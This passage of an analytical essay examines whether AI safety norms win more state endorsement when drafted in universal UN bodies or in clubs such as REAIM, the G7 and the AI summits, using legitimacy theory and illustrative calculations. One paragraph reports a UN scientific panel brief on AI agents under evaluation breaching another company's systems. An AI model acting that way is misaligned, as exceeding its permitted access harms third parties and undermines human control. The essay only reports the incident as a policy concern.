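# How the forum in which AI safety norms are made affects whether states accept them

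## What it means to object to the forum

In a June position paper for United Nations consultations on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) dismissed the outcomes of the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on "responsible AI in the military domain". It objected that some states had worked out standards "within a narrow circle" and meant to impose them on everyone else, so the results could not serve as a basis for future work. Would Russia have accepted the same standards from a body in which every state had a seat?

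Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states and companies have written hundreds of guides, principles and frameworks on AI, but only a few states take part steadily in the main international efforts. Interest has spread much faster than participation. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many governments now have opinions about rules they did not help write. When one of them declines to sign, it may object to the text or to the forum that produced it. Taking the same text to the UN should win signatures if the objection is to the forum, but could take years and win none if the objection is to the text.

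### The terms

A *norm* is a shared standard of conduct, binding or not, that states or companies are expected to follow. The *forum* is the body or process in which the norm is drafted and adopted. A *universal body* is a forum open to every state on equal terms, such as the UN General Assembly. A *club* is a forum that selects its members by invitation, shared values, region or capability. The standard example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

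A forum's size does not determine whether it is a club or universal. The 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul drew nearly 100 countries, but it was still a club, because Russia was not invited owing to its invasion of Ukraine, as Fortune (2024) reported. Calling a forum "multilateral" doesn't make it universal either, since the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, which Natorski adopts, requires only three states that coordinate under general principles. Some forums also fall between the two types. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set out four ways for a summit to pick its participants: the host decides alone, members meet criteria fixed in advance, a core group is joined by the host's guests, or, in the only universal option, all countries can take part.

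*Endorsement* is a state's formal support for a text, by signature, vote, accession or public statement. *Uptake* is endorsement plus the national law, company practice and compliance that follow from it. A state can endorse a norm and then change nothing. A club text can also have effects that its list of signatories doesn't show. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits REAIM and a separate political declaration on military AI, neither of them universal, with momentum that a General Assembly resolution later built on.

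A state makes a *forum objection* when it refuses to endorse a norm that others made and justifies its refusal by who made the norm or where, rather than by the norm's content.

### Input and output legitimacy

Discussions of why a government might care who wrote a rule, even a good one, usually use terms from Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who developed them for democracies and the European Union. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, treats legitimacy as a belief that gives people a sense of obligation to comply with a decision that goes against their own interests, even where they could easily escape the penalty.

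Two kinds of argument can support that belief. *Input legitimacy* is acceptance based on who took part in making a rule and how, while *output legitimacy* is acceptance based on how well the rule works. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) explains the pair through Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, with government "by the people" as the input side and government "for the people" as the output side. The distinction goes back to a 1970 work by Scharpf, who later recalled taking it from David Easton's theory of the political system, in which demands go in and decisions come out.

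Much of this also applies when states take the place of citizens. A government that wants every country at the drafting table is arguing from input legitimacy, while one that would leave the drafting to the few states with advanced AI is arguing from output legitimacy. The two are in tension. Scharpf wrote in 1998 that consensus has the strongest claim to input legitimacy, but that where preferences conflict, the search for it may prevent any effective solution. In 2003 Scharpf added that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other. He gave output priority in that essay, although some colleagues had thought that even ranking the two equally falsified the democratic principle. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput", meaning the accountability, transparency and openness of the process between input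 and output. Complaints about closed doors are partly about throughput, and the "how" in the definition of input legitimacy covers them.

Scharpf also observed that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. States rarely object to who drafts a glossary, but a rule that affects national security or a major industry needs a far stronger justification, and rules on the most capable AI systems affect both.

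His proposed remedy for deadlock in the EU is to let groups of member states adopt solutions that apply only to themselves. Outsiders have little to object to in such a club, unless its rules affect them anyway, as export controls do. They have more reason to object when the club offers its text to the rest of the world. Russia made this objection to REAIM, whose standards it expected to be presented later as "ready-made solutions for adoption".

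Scharpf's account fits this case imperfectly, because he was explaining why people obey decisions that already bind them, whereas a state considering a declaration is free not to join. A state may think the forum fully legitimate and still reject the declaration because it dislikes the rule.

### Four different complaints

The most direct objection to a forum is that the objecting state itself had no seat when the text was drafted. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security that summits on military AI were meeting without most UN members, including Russia, and then presenting everyone else with arrangements agreed "behind closed doors". A late invitation to sign does not answer this objection, but a chance to reopen the draft might.

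A state can also call a forum unrepresentative, even when it attended the meeting. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), in September 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping them. Earlier that year Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, called for frameworks that guarantee their "fair inclusion", according to the official UN record. These speakers were stating the principle on which a refusal would rest, not rejecting a particular text. Another seat for the speaker's own country would not satisfy that principle.

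The *mandate objection* says that the body, often the UN, has no authority over the subject, whoever its members are. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Three months earlier, the United States' *Explanation of vote* against a resolution on military AI promised to reject every UN effort to assert control over AI, but welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Wider membership would not answer this objection, because the UN already has the widest membership of any international body.

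Russia makes the mandate objection in the opposite direction. It holds that military AI belongs with the UN Disarmament Commission and an expert group set up under a weapons treaty, and that the summits exist to replace that work. The summits' participants deny this, and in *Pathways to Action* (2026) they describe REAIM as a platform for ideas that "complement and reinforce" parallel initiatives. Velasco and colleagues suggest that a mandate is stronger when the participating countries agree on it explicitly. This is sensible, but it does little to answer the objections of a state that doesn't participate.

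The last complaint is that the sponsor is a rival. In its paper, Russia treats "responsible" military AI as a device for a certain group of countries to keep its lead and hold back "undesirable" ones. The Trump administration made a similar complaint about China in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, warning that international AI governance efforts were increasingly subject to the influence of the Chinese Communist Party, as quoted in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China's version is vaguer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by warning against "fear-mongering" and confrontation, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global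 AI governance* (2026). The spokesperson was reacting to what the executives said at least as much as to who they were.

The rival-sponsor objection is the closest of the four to an objection to content. A government that lacks the staff or time to work out every consequence of a text may reasonably treat the sponsor's identity as evidence of whom the text will favour.

Governments rarely make these complaints separately. Russia makes all four in its paper and also objects to the substance, for instance by rejecting "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective and non-legal categories. The paper doesn't show which of these complaints would have been enough on its own for Russia to refuse.

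### The legitimacy discount

What one would like to know is how much support the forum itself costs. Call this the *legitimacy discount*, the endorsement a text loses because of its forum:

D = p(universal) − p(club)

p(club) is the share of invited states that endorse a text when a club has made it, and p(universal) is the share of *the same states* that would endorse *the same text* if a universal body had made it. If D is 0.2, the text loses the support of one invited state in five because a club made it. Invited states are those asked to endorse the text, whether or not they helped draft it. For example, a club of ten might write a text and then open it to fifty states, including its own members. If one of the other forty refused because it had no seat when the text was drafted, that refusal would count towards D.

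The comparison has to hold three things fixed:

- The wording. Drafters in a universal body often soften a text to reach consensus. If twenty more states then sign, they may have come for the softer text.
- The legal force. A treaty and a declaration can contain identical sentences and still carry very different risks for a government.
- The act required. A vote for a resolution costs a delegation less than a signature under a list of commitments, and joining a consensus may take no more than silence.

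Comparing support for military AI texts in two forums can be misleading when the wording, the act of support and the set of states also differ. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. At the next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text on offer, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Support was 94 per cent at the UN and 41 per cent at A Coruña, but the gap of 53 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the forum alone. A yes vote at the UN endorsed general efforts to address "opportunities and challenges" and a three-day exchange of views, while a signature at A Coruña was a commitment to 20 principles, including human responsibility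 for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command.

A state's objection can also reflect a change of government rather than a problem with the forum. The United States voted against this UN resolution in 2025, but it had voted for a similar one in the same forum in 2024, under the previous administration.

An invented example shows what the formula is meant to leave out. In a world of 100 states, a club invites 70 to sign a text, and 40 do. Of the 60 that don't sign, 30 were never invited, 15 reject the content, 10 lack the staff to assess it, and 5 would sign the same text at the UN. Now suppose the UN adopts the text word for word and asks for the same kind of signature, and 25 of the 30 uninvited states support it there.

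| Group of states | Number | Endorse at the club | Endorse at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in either forum | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reject the content | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lack staff to assess it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Object to the forum | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Not invited by the club | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 70 |

Support rises from 40 states in the club to 70 in the universal body, but the forum objection explains only 5 of the 30 new endorsements. The other 25 come from states that had not been asked before. Among the 70 states invited to the club, p(club) is 40/70, or about 57 per cent, and p(universal) is 45/70, or about 64 per cent. D is therefore 5/70, or roughly 7 percentage points.

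The 25 still matter more to anyone who wants wide coverage, but a club could in principle win over many of them just by inviting more states.

Small changes to the example show two weaknesses in D. Suppose that 5 of the 40 signatories share the American view of the UN and would refuse the text there. The UN then gains 5 of the invited states and loses 5, so D is zero even though 10 governments care a great deal about the forum. Because D is a net figure, it can be low when strong objections cancel out. Suppose instead that UN staff brief the 10 states that could not assess the text, and that all 10 then sign. D triples to 15/70, about 21 points, although none of those 10 ever objected to the club. The forum changed their decision through practical help rather than legitimacy, and telling these two effects apart requires looking at the reasons states give as well as the count.

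No government receives the same text from both a club and a universal body on the same day, so at least one of the two shares is always an estimate.

### Who makes frontier AI safety norms

REAIM deals with military use. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and norms for its safety come from a wider set of forums:

- UN bodies. Besides the scientific panel there is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, with a first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and a second due in New York in May 2027. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI in September 2026.
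- The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, which Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, credits with attracting political attention and resources but not with durable results. Switzerland hosts the next one in June 2027.
- Coalitions that form around a single text. Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the support of 22 leaders, asking among other things for testing before deployment.
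- The G7, whose Hiroshima AI Process produced principles and a code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019.
- Regional bodies: the European Union with its binding AI Act, the Council of Europe, and the African states behind a 2025 declaration.
- Companies. A *lab-led commitment* is a safety pledge or policy written mainly by the firms that develop frontier AI. Some of these pledges pass through a summit, as when leading developers promised in Seoul to present risk management frameworks in Paris. China has already applied a forum objection to this group. Asked about the American executives' calls for a slowdown, its foreign ministry replied that no single country "or enterprise" could develop effective solutions alone, and named the UN as the main channel, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of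 true multilateralism* (2026).

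## The case for making AI rules in a universal body

The Group of 77 is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, usually with China. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. It added that governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by" the most technologically capable countries.

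China also makes the case in its own name. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He repeated China's call to make the UN the main channel and asked for developing countries to have a greater voice. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, admits members by invitation, but its leaders also argued for a universal forum in a statement on AI at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025.

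*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives the fullest version of the argument. The UN Secretary-General set up this body of outside experts in October 2023, and its members spoke for themselves rather than for their employers. Because a UN-appointed body is likely to favour the UN, the report's reasons matter more than its conclusion.

### Four arguments

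The oldest argument for a universal body is sovereign equality. The UN Charter treats all states as equals, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A small state can therefore decline to sign rules written by a small club of states, but those rules may still affect it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how EU standards spread through the "Brussels Effect" to countries that had no part in writing them. Companies such as Google and OpenAI set de facto standards in a similar way. If a country will have to live with a rule whether it signs or not, its only real chance to consent is during the drafting. This argument applies much more to the EU's AI Act, which has a large market behind it, than to a summit declaration, which gives outsiders little to comply with.

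The Group of 77 uses "sovereignty" to mean consent by governments. In January 2026 it asked for the UN Global Dialogue to keep "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcomes. China uses the term more broadly. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced to take sides. That seems to be a complaint about pressure on buyers more than about who drafts the rules.

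A second argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it, which democratic theorists call the all-affected principle. The Advisory Body put it in terms of equity, but also made the practical point that participants decide which risks get discussed. It listed subjects that some regions care about and that the major initiatives had largely neglected, including the governance of training data, access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy suggests what else might come up. As Okolo and Raji explain, the strategy covers environmental damage and risks to African values, whereas the EU sorts AI systems by level of risk.

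A universal forum would therefore probably produce a different text than a smaller one would. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Someone who wants every affected country to have a say should welcome a shift towards capacity-building, but someone who mainly wants testing requirements for frontier models may not.

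The all-affected principle also doesn't settle how much say each country should get. One vote per state gives a resident of Tuvalu far more weight than a resident of India, and in both cases the government casts the vote.

The lock-in argument is that rules written by the current leaders help keep them ahead. A few companies and states have most of the chips, data and expertise, so their practices become the default, and the rules come to reflect what those companies can already do. A requirement for months of expert testing before release, for example, might be a minor expense for a company with thousands of engineers but too expensive for a new one in Nairobi. Latecomers then buy from the leaders, who gain more money and more influence over the next set of rules. Okolo and Raji call this a "reinforcing cycle". The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence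 Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, adds that these countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. China is therefore speaking for the excluded states while holding the second-largest share of the computing power they lack. It is unclear whether a universal forum would break the cycle. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is open to all states, but a state-backed Chinese academy leads its push to standardise how people evaluate AI models, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Writing a technical standard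 takes engineers and travel money, which membership does not provide. The Group of 77 seems well aware of this, since most of its Geneva statement was about financing, technology transfer and training.

The last argument is about safety. If one country has strict rules, a developer or a criminal can work from a laxer one, and the harm can still cross the border. Strict countries then come under pressure to relax their rules. The Advisory Body concluded that AI governance "must span the globe to be effective", and that red lines would be enforceable only with global buy-in. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, similarly argues that no country can escape the risks or contain them alone.

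The strength of this argument depends on how many countries can host the dangerous activity. The Advisory Body noted in a footnote that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. Only a few states can host the training of a frontier model this year, and a rule that bound the United States and China would cover most of it. A few years later, many more people can afford a model of the same ability, so a rule would have to bind many more states. The argument is therefore weak for rules on training frontier models and much stronger for rules on misuse once the technology has spread.

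The argument for closing every gap also conflicts with the argument from sovereignty. A government that insists on consent wants to be free to refuse, but closing every gap requires every government to accept. The Group of 77 asks for respect for each country's "policy space", and the South Centre asks for "interoperability, not uniformity". A text that satisfied both might be too loose to close any gaps. Supporters could answer that governments comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. If true, this would reconcile the two arguments, but it needs evidence from actual cases.

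### What excluded states do instead of signing

In his 2011 article *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya gave the name *norm subsidiarity* to the process in which weaker states create their own rules to protect their autonomy from more powerful ones. These states may be responding to domination or abuse, but also to neglect, when the bodies that make global rules ignore their region's concerns.

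Acharya had earlier written about "norm localisation", in which states import a foreign norm and adapt it to local conditions. With subsidiarity, states develop norms to govern their relations with the great powers. Acharya's main example is the Bandung Conference of 1955, where newly independent Asian and African states developed a norm against joining military pacts that served the great powers. SEATO, the American-backed pact for the region, had only two Southeast Asian members, Thailand and the Philippines. Norms of this kind can also support a global principle, such as non-intervention, that powerful states endorse and then violate. This may be why the same governments both write their own regional rules and praise the UN Charter.

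Applied to AI, the theory predicts that countries left out of a club will not only decline to sign its rules but also make competing ones. The strategy of the 55-member African Union is the best candidate for such a response. Okolo and Raji write that dozens of African experts informed the strategy, which aims to find African solutions to the continent's problems. But they note that it shares some language with the EU's AI Act, which looks more like localisation. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization fits the theory less well, because Acharya was explaining the behaviour of weak states.

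Norm subsidiarity gives a reason to think that excluding states from rule-making fragments the rules, which supports part of the case for the UN. It doesn't show that including them would prevent fragmentation, since a government that values its autonomy might want a regional text even after helping to write a global one.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The usual evidence of exclusion is a count by the Advisory Body. It chose seven AI initiatives that span more than one region and lie outside the UN:

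- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

It then counted how many of the seven each UN member was party to.

| Initiatives a country was party to | Number of countries |
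|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The seven countries in the top row are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 in the bottom row make up 61 per cent of the UN's 193 members. They include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

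The top row is less striking than it looks, because its seven countries are the G7 and one of the seven initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have joined all seven. The initiatives also overlap, since the Seoul summit was the successor to Bletchley. The bottom row is more informative, because joining any one initiative would have kept a country out of it.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, responded to the count from a leaked draft, before its official publication. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) saw nothing ominous in the G7's lead. He argued that AI has advanced the most in G7 countries, so they have the most urgent need to act as well as the means. He added that small groups of like-minded states move faster and achieve more concrete results than a body of 193.

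The Advisory Body conceded some of this in its final report, which called selectivity "understandable at an early stage" and said that representation matters more as governance matures. Its slides on the same findings also lend Kerry's argument a little support, since only nine of the 60 leading AI nations are among the 118. The other 109 are mostly countries that had little AI to regulate. But this only addresses who can regulate AI development. Countries with no AI industry still use AI and suffer from its misuse, so they have a claim under the second argument.

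Kerry's other objection was that the count misses indirect participation. The G7 invites African Union leaders and other guests to its summits, and 53 countries had joined a "friends group" for its Hiroshima AI Process. Kerry also listed 19 countries of the global South that take part in at least one of these efforts. The Advisory Body had already counted at least five of them (China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria) because they signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the list adds fewer than 19 countries to the total. Summit guests and supporters who join afterwards have also usually missed the drafting, which is what the excluded states complain about.

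The count's biggest limit is that it provides almost no evidence about refusal. Most of the 118 countries were never asked to join the G7 statement or the Bletchley Declaration, so they had no chance to turn them down. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the OECD principles, but their absence could reflect disapproval, lack of staff or lack of interest. The legitimacy discount concerns states that receive an invitation, so it can't be calculated from these figures. The count supports the claim that most countries had no part in the main texts, but it doesn't show whether they would have signed the same texts at the UN.

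### What the UN has built

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN now has both. The UN General Assembly set out their mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted by consensus that August.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The United States voted against their appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish shorter briefs as it sees fit.

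The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't negotiate a text line by line. In 2027 the co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Neither body can deal with military AI or adopt rules. The Assembly can pass resolutions on AI, but the UN does not yet have a standing body that drafts AI rules.

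Developing countries did not get everything they wanted from the Panel's design. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for them, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some channel for guiding the Panel and a greater part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such influence, and the negotiators settled on a vague resolution. Speaking for the Group of 77 at the adoption, Iraq said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, according to the UN's meeting summary. These governments therefore accepted a text they had reservations about from a forum in which they all had a seat, although the text was easy to accept because it imposes no obligations.

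The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, days before the Geneva meeting. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. The Panel also said that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

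In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, stopping that incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, and a local failure could spread across borders. This is better evidence for giving outsiders a say than for the claim that every gap matters, because an effective American rule could have covered agents under evaluation at an American company.

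Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is more than twice the 75 countries that were party to at least one of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, although attending a meeting commits a government to much less than endorsing a text. The United States took part only at working level. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

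- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still determine who benefits.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these. Nothing in them tells a frontier developer what to test or when to stop.

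Supporters of the UN often acknowledge how hard it is to agree binding rules there. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported. A senior official of the telecommunication union added that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) sympathise with the Dialogue's aims but note that it has no authority to turn discussion into commitments. In *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), Chatham House had already called the new mechanisms "mostly powerless", but hoped that they might still produce non-binding norms with some influence. So far the UN has done well on input legitimacy but has achieved little output legitimacy.

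### Two scientific reports on AI

The summit process produced its own scientific reports, which allow a rough comparison between forums. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

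Bengio chairs one of the two projects and co-chairs the other, and both rely on existing research. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found that the reports cover many of the same issues, from biosecurity to the labour market, and that both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The summit report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the UN report also has to cover opportunities and includes farming, culture and the environment. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members, whereas most governments had no representative on the summit report's advisory panel.

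A wider mandate and a need for consensus may have drawbacks. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares official definitions of AI since 2019 and argues that the Panel's definition, which 40 experts had to agree on, obscures the people who build these systems. Salvaggio attributes this to an attempt to look neutral.

A government that dismissed the International AI Safety Report because it came from a summit, then accepted the same findings from the UN, would clearly be objecting to the forum. The Group of 77's statement in Geneva is partial evidence of such an objection. It said the UN Panel's report confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had raised, and it treated the Panel as a shared scientific foundation. But the findings it picked out were about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, so the group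 may have been welcoming the content as much as the source. The statement did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which is consistent with either explanation.

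## The case for starting with the states that can act

Those who would rather not start at the UN fall into two camps with little in common. One argues on practical grounds that few countries build frontier AI, that small groups agree faster and on more, and that other states will come to accept a rule once they see it work. The other, whose main advocate is the United States, argues on grounds of sovereignty that the UN would be the wrong body to govern AI even if it moved fast.

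### Small groups and strict rules

Training a frontier model takes huge data centres and a steady supply of the best chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concluded that international governance could therefore focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Belfield added that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made these bottlenecks less important.

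The argument for small groups is older than frontier AI. David Victor, an American political scientist, made it about climate change in a 2006 article, *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, and in the book *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). About a dozen large emitters produce most of the emissions, so an agreement among them would bring most of the benefit. Every further country adds its own interests, and where all must consent, negotiators end up with a text that the least willing can accept. In a small group, a government can offer to do more if the others do too, and can check whether they did. Victor also thought that governments promise more when a promise isn't legally binding, because they have less to fear from falling short. He wanted the group to grow over time, and one of his models was the world trade system, which began in 1947 with 23 countries and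 expanded as others negotiated their entry.

Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth and breadth. *Depth* is how far an agreement moves its members from what they would have done without it, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined it in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). *Breadth* is the number of members.

An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose states are negotiating how many days of independent testing a frontier model must undergo before release, and every member has to agree. The number of days, d, is then the lowest of the members' upper limits. If s is the share of the world's frontier training that takes place in member states, a rough measure of what the rule achieves is

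E = d × s

| Members | Days of testing (d) | Share of training covered (s) | Effect (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states that host most frontier training | 60 | 0.90 | 54 |
| Those 5 and 20 others | 30 | 0.98 | 29.4 |
| All 193 UN members | 5 | 1.00 | 5 |

Bringing in the other 188 states raises coverage by ten percentage points and cuts testing from 60 days to 5.

The table assumes that the capable states are also willing. Suppose instead that one of the five, home to half of all frontier training, will accept no more than 10 days. An agreement among all five would then achieve 10 × 0.9 = 9. An agreement among only the other four would achieve more, at 60 × 0.4 = 24, but it would leave most frontier training uncovered, and their companies would compete against a rival under lighter rules.

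This matters more for AI than for climate, Victor's subject. Almost every country has emissions to cut, so each new member of a climate agreement has some reason to ask for a weaker text. A testing rule places little burden on a country without a frontier developer, and that country may want a stricter one. It is more likely to ask for something else in return, such as financing or training, which lengthens the talks without necessarily weakening the tests. The state least willing to accept strict tests may already be in the small group.

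The trade-off isn't fixed, either. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom modelled an agreement that starts with the most willing states and admits others in stages. They found that it can grow large and still stay deeper than one that all states negotiate at once, which supports Victor. Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) shows that the trade-off depends on every member having to accept the same level of obligation, which is more useful to defenders of the UN. A universal AI agreement could impose strict obligations on the states that host frontier training and much lighter ones on everyone else.

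### Who would sit in each track

Velasco and colleagues propose starting small with the AI summits by splitting the series into two tracks. They made the proposal in a memo written before the Paris summit of February 2025 and republished in January 2026.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks | Uses of AI in the public interest and its effects on society |
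| Governments | A core group that meets set criteria | A wider group that the host invites or Track 1's steering committee proposes |
| Who sets the agenda | Track 1 members | The host |
| Political declarations | The main focus | Other kinds of result |

The criteria for Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its expert talent and its regulation of AI. On that basis the memo names 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also join, but as observers if membership were limited to countries.

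All 16 attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Another 13 governments that attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration would now move to the outer track: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The core would have no member from Africa or Latin America. It would leave out Switzerland, which will host the next summit, even though only Track 1 members could bid to host under the proposal.

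The EU and five of its member states take six of the 16 places on the list, although most of the computing power is in the United States and China, so capability alone doesn't explain the selection. The Europeans presumably qualify under the criterion about regulation, and the government of Brazil or Kenya could fairly ask why it doesn't qualify too.

Velasco and colleagues credit universal participation with the broadest legitimacy but warn of "watered-down outcomes". They acknowledge that a few powerful countries could dominate a group with fixed membership, and they propose that the summits keep in regular contact with the UN to make up some of the lost legitimacy.

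Their best evidence for the summit format is its speed. Six months after Bletchley, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. But the governments at Seoul were the same mixed group as at Bletchley, including Rwanda and Chile. The speed of the summits therefore supports meeting with about 30 governments rather than 193, but it doesn't support cutting the 30 to 16.

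### What the states outside can answer

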